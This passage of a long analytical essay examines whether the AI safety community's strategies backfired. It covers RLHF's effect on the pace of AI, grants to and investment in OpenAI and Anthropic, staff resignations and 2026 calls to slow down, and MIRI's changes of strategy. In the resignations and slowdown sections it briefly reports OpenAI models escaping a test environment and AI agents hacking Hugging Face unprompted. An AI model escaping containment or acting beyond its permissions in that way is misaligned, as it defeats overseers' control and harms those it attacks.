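Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so his figures imply that RLHF saved AI companies at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's estimate of a few days comes from his guess that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over four years. He called this "in some sense" a big acceleration for one person and said it would be wrong to dismiss it.

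All these numbers are guesses, but neither man thought that RLHF had brought powerful AI forward by years. Habryka worried at least as much about the number of companies competing to build it. He thought that AI would be much harder to regulate once Google and Microsoft had both committed to it, and that they would be less careful than the labs already in the lead.

### Who else would have developed it?

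Christiano's defence depends on the claim that somebody else would soon have developed RLHF. He thought Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka did not accept Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman also cared about safety and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano's circle had not influenced.

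The other early examples came largely from alignment researchers. At DeepMind, Irving led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, trained its own assistant in a similar way and presented this as alignment research. *What just happened?* makes this its main objection to the claim that others would have trained chatbots with RLHF anyway, since these researchers could say the same about their colleagues.

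DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he had expected Sparrow to fail because the method "seemed too easy". He added that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." This counts against Christiano because it suggests that RLHF mattered commercially and that a leading company might have been slower to try it without a safety researcher pushing for it. Still, a company that doubted the method in 2021 would have had a strong reason to try it as soon as a competitor succeeded, and a competitor could have succeeded with supervised training alone.

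### Would waiting have led to a sharper jump?

Christiano's remaining argument was about an overhang, unused potential that could later allow a sudden leap. Without RLHF, he wrote, people would underestimate language models for longer and then react more abruptly when they found out. Similarly, if investment stayed low for now, it would grow faster later. He would much rather the first AI systems able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, presumably because it is harder to multiply a budget that is already huge. He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of going slower.

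Ngo answers that, on the most basic model of progress, starting sooner lets people get further. A commenter defending the overhang argument agreed that early work makes powerful AI arrive sooner, but said progress through any given level of capability would be slower because companies would reach that level with less computing power. That would give people more months with models that are nearly dangerous, when safety research and political action should be easier.

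Suppose, with invented dates, that researchers in January 2027 can either push ahead or wait.

| | Push ahead | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Models become nearly dangerous | January 2029 | January 2031 |
| Months until they are fully dangerous | 24 | 12 |
| Models become fully dangerous | January 2031 | January 2032 |

Pushing ahead loses 24 months of early preparation and gains 12 months of work with nearly dangerous models. It therefore helps overall only if a later month is worth more than two earlier ones. Christiano might accept that it is, since he expects the great majority of effective safety work to happen when people have such models to study.

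The benefit disappears if success attracts money that speeds up the supply of chips. If the dangerous stretch then lasts 12 months in both cases, pushing ahead loses two years for no benefit. The commenter who defended the argument conceded that impressive demonstrations could speed up the chip supply in this way. According to Ngo, AI investment accounted for 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and the capital spending of five technology companies exceeded global investment in oil and gas production.

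These figures do not refute the argument. One defender said that chip factories were already at capacity, so more money could not produce many more chips soon. Another said that the supply would have surged whenever the race began, and faster if the race had begun later. Ngo complains that the argument is in some sense impossible to refute, because its supporters can always imagine a worse alternative. He is right about the general claim, but some versions can be tested. Anyone who says that a launch will not speed up chip production can forecast production before the launch and check afterwards. Christiano's post did not estimate how much slower later progress would be, so later events cannot show that he was wrong about it.

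Some people in the community now expect AI to improve its own software so quickly that new hardware hardly matters. Ngo thinks this makes the argument for using up spare hardware early incoherent, because doing so would only have brought that rapid self-improvement closer. The defender replied that even self-improvement this rapid would go more slowly on fewer chips. Another commenter thought it would probably arrive just as investment in hardware was growing fastest, which would make the attempt to use up spare hardware about as badly timed as possible.

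At least one commenter who had found the argument "extremely convincing" came to see recent events as reasonable evidence against it.

### The reply from Anthropic

Sam Marks leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check. In a comment on *What just happened?*, Marks called the overhang arguments bad or half-baked in retrospect but defended most of Christiano's other reasoning.

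Marks admitted to working much as Christiano did, and said that Marks would have made the same choices. Marks agreed that if those choices had made things worse, it would be time to do something else, and that there was no point in claiming "this time will be different". The disagreement was about whether Christiano's choices had made things worse.

Marks thought it almost inevitable that progress on alignment would help companies sell AI, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems. Showing that RLHF sped up capabilities was therefore "far from decisive". Marks accused Ngo of assuming that the benefits were close to zero, and described ways AI could have turned out worse. Today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, and they are somewhat useful on tasks that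 computers can't score. Marks credited much of this to the choice to build AI from language models, so these benefits are weaker evidence for RLHF in particular.

Marks also defended starting with the simple method. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had worked, nobody would have known whether the improvement came from the debating or from the human judgments alone.

Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of them to luck. When Marks asked for a proper comparison of costs and benefits, he answered that it would depend on counterfactuals nobody can judge reliably. He based his case on how people had reasoned, and he wanted the community to treat appeals to such counterfactuals as rationalisation unless the speaker had shown unusual integrity. Another commenter replied that such a strict rule would exclude too many strategies that might do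 good. Ngo's rule would make harmful strategies easier to stop, but it would also stop useful ones whose benefits are hard to prove.

Ngo softened his view slightly after a reader told him that Yudkowsky, who rarely praises work at AI companies, had liked one of the RLHF papers. Ngo said this moved him a little towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that looked bad only in hindsight. A second reader then clarified that Yudkowsky had been praising a follow-up paper. Its authors realised that a model would get worse if they pushed it too hard to score well, and they measured how much. Yudkowsky was praising that foresight, not necessarily RLHF as a whole.

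Other commenters debated which problems companies would solve without help. Raemon, a regular contributor to the forum, argued that companies fix the faults they can see, so safety researchers gain little by fixing them early and should work on problems that companies ignore. Someone replied that a fault can be obvious enough to hurt sales but not obvious enough to make the world stop until somebody fixes it. If so, early work on visible problems could still be valuable, because there may not be enough time later.

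A commenter on an earlier post by Ngo offered the simpler explanation that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while models were weak. On this view, even honest researchers with good judgment would have advanced capabilities more than alignment, so that outcome is poor evidence that the researchers were fooling themselves. This is a better defence of the researchers than of the strategy, because if work that serves both purposes mostly advances capabilities, people who want to avoid that have a reason to choose different work.

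The same commenter doubted any feasible alternative would have produced a much better balance. Ngo favours research into the mathematical theory of agents, but another of his readers thought little had come of it. If that reader is right, avoiding RLHF would have slowed capabilities slightly without doing much for alignment. Whether that would have been better depends on how much the extra weeks were worth.

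### Who changed course

Christiano wrote the only detailed retrospective by a leading author of the method. Ngo gives him some credit for this but finds the result defensive, and notes that the original version did not mention ChatGPT. A later footnote refers to a "ChatGPT-style wakeup", and Christiano argued about ChatGPT at length with Habryka in the comments. Ngo says the closest Irving has come to a retrospective is a post explaining his move to the British government's AI Security Institute. In it, Irving wrote that technical safety work at AI companies both improves safety and speeds up progress. He thought the arguments for doing this work were correct in many cases but "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

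Several of the researchers left, but hardly any did so because they had concluded that RLHF did harm. Christiano moved to theoretical research almost two years before ChatGPT came out, later worked in government, and has since announced a return to theory. In 2023 he was still excited about improving RLHF. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, joined Christiano's small research organisation. A commenter cited these two moves as evidence against Ngo's theory that people had followed money and prestige. Ngo replied that someone who has already spent a few years at a famous company gains less by staying.

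The member of the reinforcement learning team who had objected to the case for WebGPT came closest to publicly giving up a line of work. This researcher had studied how models go wrong when they pursue an imperfect measure of success, and no longer believed that this research would help alignment in the way they had hoped. They were still confident that it had not advanced capabilities, so they were describing it as ineffective rather than harmful.

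Nobody could have withdrawn RLHF by the time its commercial effects were clear, because OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had working versions in 2022. Anthropic has since handed much of the rating to AI systems, but that extended the method and was not a response to evidence of harm.

If RLHF had to be stopped, the time to do it was before its publication in 2017, when there was no product to judge it by. Christiano thought it was unrealistic to hope that companies would never think of using it.

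Researchers did try to hold back a different idea, chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by having a model write out its reasoning. Ngo praises Janus, an independent researcher, for not publicising it, despite knowing about it more than a year before it became widespread. But a commenter who had urged the research group EleutherAI to keep quiet about the technique wrote that it was unclear whether the silence had made any difference, and that they might not do it again.

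Safety researchers could still stop working on the method themselves. Marks thinks companies can often assign commercially useful alignment work to staff who are not motivated by safety. If so, the researchers who gave it up could work on something else, but companies would keep training their models in much the same way.

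## Has the community changed its mind about frontier AI companies?

The people who developed RLHF mostly worked for the companies that later sold it, and much of the AI safety community thought they should work there. Members of the community invested in frontier AI companies, gave one of them a large grant, took jobs there and encouraged others to apply. They reasoned that somebody would build powerful AI anyway, so it was better for people who took the danger seriously to build it. In 2026 many employees of these companies, including some of their leaders, said publicly that AI was advancing too fast, but very few of them resigned.

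### A grant in return for a board seat

The strategy began with DeepMind. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had given talks about the risk from AGI before starting the company, and its early investors included Jaan Tallinn, now a major funder of AI safety. The founders had some reason to listen to their investors, but Google bought the company in 2014.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so supporters could not buy shares in it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it proposed this partnership when OpenAI asked about funding for safety research. It expected most of the benefit to come from the relationship, not the money. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI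 about once a week and argue for alignment research, serious analysis of policy problems and high-quality basic research.

Open Philanthropy thought that if AI capable of transforming society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that only worked on the risks. It also found planning ten years ahead very hard, so it preferred a close relationship with a leading company to backing any particular line of research. The part of its reasoning about OpenAI's influence has held up well, since the company did become extremely important.

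The published case covered possible harm in much less detail, and did not discuss whether the money, or the endorsement that came with it, might bring dangerous AI closer. Open Philanthropy did plan informal yearly reviews and a deeper one before any renewal, to check whether OpenAI was reducing the risks or, with Open Philanthropy's help, moving towards doing so. That was a sensible test, but the follow-up questions also included whether OpenAI was still a leading group likely to make progress towards transformative AI, and a company could do well on that question by racing harder to build it.

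Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were among Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had also relied heavily on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI and DeepMind the two most suitable organisations to get close to. That judgment was reasonable, and the disclosure let readers take the ties into account. But the conflict of interest also called for an independent opinion, which disclosure does not provide.

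### Why people who feared AI built larger models

Safety-minded staff at the companies oversaw other people's work, but they also helped build more powerful models themselves. Dario Amodei led much of the effort to scale up OpenAI's language models and defended it partly on safety grounds. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values, so that people could give it feedback. According to *What just happened?*, Geoffrey Irving supported this approach, while Christiano opposed it inside the company.

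By Hao's account, Amodei also argued that OpenAI should build its next model as fast as possible but delay its release, because a large lead over less careful competitors would give the company time to make the model safe. OpenAI trained that model, GPT-3, on 10,000 of Nvidia's most powerful chips, when doctoral students in top university laboratories considered ten a luxury.

The most senior researchers at DeepMind had paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. Many people there who took AGI seriously thought an AI would have to learn by acting in a world, even a simulated one. Irving moved there from OpenAI in 2019 and argued that language already contained much of what people had learned from the real world. The next year he helped start DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher.

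Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were also a safer route to AGI than agents that learn by trial and error. Ngo doubts they were sincere, because safety researchers at all three companies later added reinforcement learning to their language models. But someone could consistently fear training an agent from scratch and still favour using reinforcement learning to adjust a model that already imitates human writing.

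Anthropic wrote in its first paper that alignment researchers had lacked highly capable, general AI systems to work on, and that it was now "time to tackle alignment directly". Ngo finds this absurd because the company was building a general assistant so that it would have something to align.

Some of these arguments have held up better than others. Researchers can now study deception and cheating in real models, as those who wanted stronger models for experiments had hoped. The argument about a lead has held up badly. In January 2020, Amodei and several colleagues published a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how language models improve with more data, computing power and size. Ngo says it did a lot to convince academics that AGI was plausible. He also wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold the paper back, but retracted this after seeing further evidence. Whatever Amodei intended,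 OpenAI's lead did not give it time to stop, and some of the people who had built that lead left to start a competitor.

### An objection from 2017

In April 2017, within weeks of Open Philanthropy announcing the grant, Ben Hoffman's blog post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that it would make the problem worse. Hoffman reasoned that while DeepMind was comfortably ahead, it could stop and check its work if it came close to something dangerous. A credible competitor would pressure DeepMind to skip safety steps, and DeepMind's haste would in turn pressure the competitor. OpenAI's habit of publishing research would also help groups that cared less about safety. Hoffman had discussed OpenAI with many people in the community and found nobody who would defend its original plan as their own opinion.

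Several commenters thought Hoffman had misread the field. Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Baidu also had large research groups, all older than OpenAI. One commenter thought DeepMind had done far more to start a race, because its program AlphaGo had alarmed scientists and officials in Asia by beating the Go champion Lee Sedol. Another said that people would take safety more seriously if a leading AI laboratory talked about it, since MIRI had often struggled to get people to listen.

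Hoffman was right that OpenAI would become a serious competitor in a dangerous race. But he thought it more likely that neither company was working on anything very relevant to superintelligence. In that case, he expected OpenAI to do harm mainly by drawing money, attention and talent away from organisations that worked directly on alignment. That second view looks much less accurate now.

Hoffman's warning had little effect. Ngo wishes somebody had pressed these points on the community five or ten years ago, and accepts that Hoffman did roughly that and got little notice. Ngo adds that a disproportionate number of the people he respects most did notice Hoffman, but admits that this group is worryingly small.

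Critics later called the grant an obvious mistake, and one commenter replied that the best evidence for this would be that people had said so at the time. Hoffman had said so in his post, before most of the money was paid. He got part of the argument wrong, so his post doesn't show that the mistake was obvious, but Open Philanthropy could have considered the main objection early in the grant.

### What Karnofsky said about the grant later

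In an interview in early 2023, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he called the claim that OpenAI was a negative force "highly debatable". He guessed that if OpenAI had not existed, another company would be doing similar things with less interest in the risks. He also judged the grant separately from the company, since much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in early decisions. The circulating transcript garbles his overall verdict, so it is unclear how highly he ranked the grant, but he clearly had not concluded that it was harmful.

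By then Karnofsky had left the board, citing a conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, now his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, was one of the directors who fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat.

A critic later argued that Altman's return showed how little Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI had achieved, and that the grant had also made the company look respectable and encouraged people to work there. A defender replied that prediction markets had put some chance on Altman staying out, and that nobody would have called the grant's influence small if he had. Someone else thought Open Philanthropy had been right to buy the board seat but that the community had done too little to keep it.

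The defender is right that one week is a poor test of a bet made six years earlier. But the week also exposed a weakness in the plan. The directors could legally dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make the decision last once staff and investors opposed it.

The grant's largest effect may have come through the people who joined OpenAI. One participant in an online discussion thought the money itself had hardly sped up AI, but guessed that everyone who joined OpenAI for altruistic reasons had together brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. That is far more than the weeks that Christiano and Oliver Habryka attributed to the release of ChatGPT. The participant still thought it was probably good that these people worked there, because of their influence and safety research, and said most would have joined without the grant. Another commenter replied that a speed-up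 of that size would make the grant look worse. They disagreed mainly about what the community had gained in return for speeding up AI.

### Investing in Anthropic

Anthropic gave the community a chance to support a company founded by people it knew and trusted. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, later joined Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz as an investor, buying $500 million of non-voting shares.

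Tallinn says his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have had other investors if he had refused. His donations also grow with his wealth, and he expects the world to need them more if AI advances quickly. He says Anthropic's founders wanted investors like him so that venture capitalists' desire for profit would not shape the company's early strategy.

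He accepts that critics can fairly ask what happens when many people follow the same policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new company raises the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and needs five investors. Each believes there is a 95 percent chance that someone else would invest in their place. Each investment then seems to add only 0.05 points of risk, so an investor who expects to lower the risk by 0.1 points through later donations has a good reason to invest. If all five invest, their donations together lower the risk by half a point, but if the company could not have started without them, their investments raise it by a full point.

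If ordinary venture capitalists would have funded the company anyway, refusing would have changed little, even if all five had done it. One of Tallinn's critics came to accept that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars elsewhere. But refusing would certainly have withheld the community's approval, which is partly why Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, turned down a chance to invest. He also did not want to take part in something he thought increased the risk, or to become biased in Anthropic's favour.

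Tallinn said that concern about signalling approval had also made him hesitate, and that he had discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Looking back, he did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined, though he allowed that the difference might not have shown yet. He also conceded that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so if dangerous AI arrives very soon, the profits may come too late to pay for any safety work.

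### Where the researchers went

The community helped Anthropic recruit, which gave the company more support than investors' money alone could have bought. Prominent members encouraged engineers to apply, and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, still recommended jobs there after Anthropic had started selling its models to large companies and the military. Critics objected that Anthropic had once seemed committed to not pushing the frontier of capabilities and that people should judge it by that standard. Ngo makes the same point about Amodei, who never publicly stated such an intention. Without a public statement, employees and supporters had nothing definite to hold him to when the company changed course.

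In the second part of *Have we already lost?*, Lawrence Chan thought that Anthropic employed the largest share of the AI safety workforce in 2024, weighted by skill, but less than half. By April 2026, he thought it clearly had a majority. A plan that depends on Anthropic staying ahead needs talented people to work there, so he did not call this bad in itself. But if Anthropic is wrong about an important question, or if profit and status distort its thinking, much of the community will make the same mistake. He concluded that the community "does not really have an independent existence outside of Anthropic".

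One reader called this an exaggeration and pointed to the many safety organisations that are not Anthropic. The reader wrote that if Chan meant these organisations were too friendly to Anthropic, he should say so. Another thought the claim was false for governance, policy and public opinion but plausible for technical research. A third gave two reasons why technical researchers might want to work inside a company. Small models do not show much of the behaviour that worries people, and companies publish their findings late or not at all, so an outsider can spend months discovering something a company already knows.

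Chan gave his impression rather than a count, and it depends on how he weighs skill. Even the weaker claim about technical research would show that the community moved closer to the companies as its doubts about them grew. One commenter noted that working closely with a frontier AI company can reliably increase someone's influence without making it easier to predict whether that influence will be good.

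### The letter and the resignations

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and that the letter followed news that two OpenAI models had escaped a closed test environment. The signatories asked for a way to slow everyone down, but did not promise to leave their companies or to slow them while others carried on.

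Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August, and Jacob Coxon resigned from the company on 8 September. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In posts quoted in The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

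Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds details that support both the view that Coxon was sincere and Anthropic's defence. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still owned some in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared it would under pressure. He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify moving faster.

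Three days after Coxon's resignation, Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushed every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He said his complaint was not about one company, but he thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as serious as the OpenAI system's attack on Hugging Face. He was about to join METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Rai (2026) wrote in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* that Benton wanted companies to disclose how far their AI systems had come in improving themselves, and to report safety incidents and near misses.

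Benton's departure is better evidence about the community's strategy than Coxon's, even though Coxon's announcement got over 115 million views. Coxon worked on making models more capable, whereas Benton had the kind of job the strategy recommends, on a safety team at the company the community trusted most. Benton decided he would do more good outside the company.

Ngo had written in August that "not a single Anthropic employee has publicly resigned" over the company's move to the frontier. Neither resignation contradicts that claim if it is read narrowly. Coxon joined long after the move, so he can't have left over it, and Benton objected to the whole industry's behaviour. But Ngo also suggested that Anthropic's staff had grown used to each small step and stopped noticing how far the company had gone. Within weeks, two of them had publicly rejected the race it was in, so that suggestion looks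 too strong as a description of all the staff.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, the day after Benton's post, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei gave two reasons. First, since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the attack on Hugging Face, a large group of AI agents had worked together on hacking that nobody had asked for. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet.

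He proposed three steps: frontier companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but they do not slow it down, so Anthropic was not yet promising to go slower on its own. It did later delay training its next model.

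Earlier in the year, Amodei published an essay that Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read as affirming Amodei's commitment to racing on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. By September, Amodei's tone had changed, and he was saying that companies must slow down together and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei did not say his earlier strategy had been a mistake. He still thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his view, current models are informative enough that researchers could make good use of extra time.

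On this account, which may be correct, going fast was right at first and became dangerous later. A similar argument, which Ngo attributes to the researcher Carl Shulman, is that companies and governments will tolerate only so much delay, so it is better to save the delay for when it matters most. A critic can reply that people could have used more time after 2023 to write laws and improve security, neither of which depends on experiments with powerful models. Ngo himself complains that Amodei helped start the race by pushing OpenAI to scale up, and then gave that race as a reason for Anthropic to compete.

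Altman agreed the same day and promised OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Musk said Amodei was right. The Cyprus Mail reports that Demis Hassabis also supported outside access, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted each company to set its own pace and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia rejected a pause. President Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and said a slowdown would only help China.

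### Bengio's appeal and the case for staying

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked employees who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies. He wrote that safety work there was not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and sometimes conflicted with the goal of getting the next model ready to sell. He admitted that before ChatGPT's release changed his mind, he had dismissed colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm.

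Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he runs that is trying to build safe AI. He wrote that it lacked time and people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. This doesn't make his argument wrong, and the money gives people who leave other jobs to move to. But he is asking them to switch from one plan for building safe AI to another, and nobody yet knows whether LawZero's will work.

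He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. Researchers inside a company can study models and fix problems before release. Amodei's first step could weaken this reason. He named METR, which Benton was joining, as an example of an outside evaluator that might get employee-like access. If such arrangements work, some people could leave a company and still see much of what they need.

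Frontier AI companies are harder to influence from outside. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic's offer is good evidence for Amodei's "race to the top", the idea that a careful company at the frontier can push its competitors to copy its safety practices. A small company with weak models would probably not have had the same effect. But Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of AI for weeks, and the public alarm after Coxon's resignation may have made both men more willing to act. Someone who leaves can also influence those who stay. After Coxon's posts, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI might kill everyone, and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He also said that Anthropic was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

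Some community members suggested that unhappy employees should stay but refuse to do harmful work. They argued that firing a respected colleague for following their conscience would embarrass the company and might embolden other employees to refuse too. Sceptics answered that a rich company could instead give the person harmless work and wait for a better excuse to fire them. They added that outsiders can easily verify a resignation, whereas an employee who stays may wrongly believe they are resisting.

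Sam Marks of Anthropic suggested that people who stay might be like medics in a war they wish would end, or like engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this also helps their army fight. He thought the second comparison might be closer. Ngo liked it and extended it to a group that sets out to prevent a great war and ends up working on weapons. Each improvement might save civilians if war comes, but it could also attract investment in more weapons, and the group would no longer be able to tell its sincere members from those who had found a good excuse.

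Marks proposed that people check their motives by asking whether they would want every company to have their results. Someone who would gladly share a safety method with competitors is probably not just trying to help their employer win. Marks also admitted to publishing less than before. Some of the work was too routine to publish, and some would have revealed how Anthropic trains its models. Some would also have helped competitors commercially, so publishing it would have meant arguing with colleagues.

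### Statements have changed more than jobs or money

By October 2026, leaders of the top AI companies were voicing criticisms that had come mainly from outsiders a few years earlier. That was a real change, and a somewhat difficult one, since investors and the US government did not want to hear it. But most of these leaders still supported the companies, even though they no longer supported the speed of the race.

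Coxon and Benton changed jobs, but two people is less than 0.2 percent of the number who signed the July letter. The full count is higher, because others have left for similar reasons over the years, and some may have done so without announcing it. Still, there is no sign yet that enough people are leaving to reverse the concentration of talent that Chan described in April.

The companies also kept growing. A second article in Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on 28 August, and that Anthropic had filed in June to sell shares on the stock market. Days after Altman endorsed a slower pace, OpenAI was considering a funding round that would value it at $1.5 trillion. Investors either did not expect a slowdown or did not think it would hurt profits.

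Advice is now more divided. Bengio's appeal gives employees a prominent reason to reconsider, but the community has never relied on him for career advice. A clearer sign of change would be if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations steered new researchers away from the companies because of evidence that working there does harm.

A stock market listing would also test the investors. People like Tallinn have had difficulty selling their shares, so their continued ownership is weak evidence of what they believe. Once they can sell, those who have lost faith in Anthropic could do so and fund its critics. But those who still believe in it could also sell, to pay for the safety work they always said the profits were for, so an outsider would need to know investors' reasons as well as whether they sold.

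## Which strategies has the community already given up?

Few people have left frontier AI companies because of the race between them, but teams in the community have given up several technical research programmes. MIRI turned from research to politics. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic turned from complete explanations of neural networks to more immediate problems. Their leaders thought the work was going too slowly or that something else was more useful. MIRI did once drop a strategy because its founder came to see it as dangerous, but that was around 2003, when the organisation was three years old.

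### MIRI's changes of course

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy statement, Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong when he first looked into how to make AI friendly, and the organisation turned to alignment around 2003.

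This is the closest the community has come to abandoning a strategy because it would do harm. Yudkowsky had launched the strategy himself, which should have made it harder to drop, according to the experiments on escalation of commitment. But he changed his mind by thinking about the problem rather than by seeing any damage, and he didn't have to persuade a large field to change course with him. The founders also hadn't adopted the strategy to reduce a risk, so it wasn't a safety strategy.

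MIRI spent the next decade building communities interested in existential risk and then studying the theory of agents. In 2017 it shifted most of its effort to a new, engineering-heavy line of research. Nate Soares, then its executive director, hoped to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without depending on gradient descent. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, and it repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's parameters to reduce its errors.

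In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private by default. It said that many startup founders find "stealth mode" useful for focus, and it encouraged its researchers to worry less about appealing to a wide audience. Secrecy can also stop others from using a safety idea to make AI more capable. Ben Pace, a commenter, called the policy very bad for outreach and for building a field, though he thought it made sense for an organisation that cared only about research progress.

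MIRI still reported "steady progress" in December 2019, although it was disappointed with its concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. He argued that alignment researchers work to a deadline, so they should drop work that is going too slowly and try something that might succeed in time.

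Few outsiders could help Soares find out what went wrong, because most of the work was private. His account may warn others away from the general approach, but a group trying something similar would have to rediscover the details of the failure.

Funding made it easier for MIRI to give up its strategy. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $4.38 million that year, more than half of what MIRI spent, and MIRI decided not to hold a formal fundraiser until it had firmer plans. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the old research and others moved to new experiments. MIRI also credited its pandemic living arrangements. Many researchers had moved to shared houses in fairly rural areas, where they tested ideas faster and changed direction more often.

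MIRI had no replacement ready. It spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, then made policy and public communication its priorities in 2023. Its leaders had lost more hope in a technical solution, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. They had also gained some hope in politics. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

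Malo Bourgon, previously chief operating officer, became chief executive at about the same time, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Soares and Yudkowsky had given up on the 2017 research long before he took over. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) set out the new objective of persuading major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier research.

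In a footnote to the 2024 strategy statement, one MIRI staff member disagreed, arguing that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. This person wanted more technical work on safety standards and expected that, over the following one to three years, influencing decision-makers at AI companies would achieve more than regulation.

A commenter on the statement went further and called MIRI's change of strategy "probably a net negative", predicting that MIRI would fail to gain much political influence but succeed in putting people off technical research.

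The first half of that prediction looks weaker now. Lawmakers were seeking Soares out by the autumn of 2026, though the attack on Hugging Face may explain this better than anything MIRI did. On the second half, Coefficient Giving roughly doubled its spending on technical safety and related work between 2024 and 2025. The field grew even if MIRI discouraged some researchers, though nobody can count how many more would otherwise have joined.

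### Why Google DeepMind lost faith in sparse autoencoders

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer neural networks, reversed course more publicly. Early on, they found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons.

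A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to untangle these combinations. It takes the activations at one point in a model, a list of numbers x, and approximates them as a weighted sum, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + .... Each d is a "feature", a fixed pattern of activity from a large dictionary that the autoencoder learns, and each f is that feature's strength. Training penalises both approximation error and the use of many features at once, so most strengths are zero. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a single concept that a person could name.

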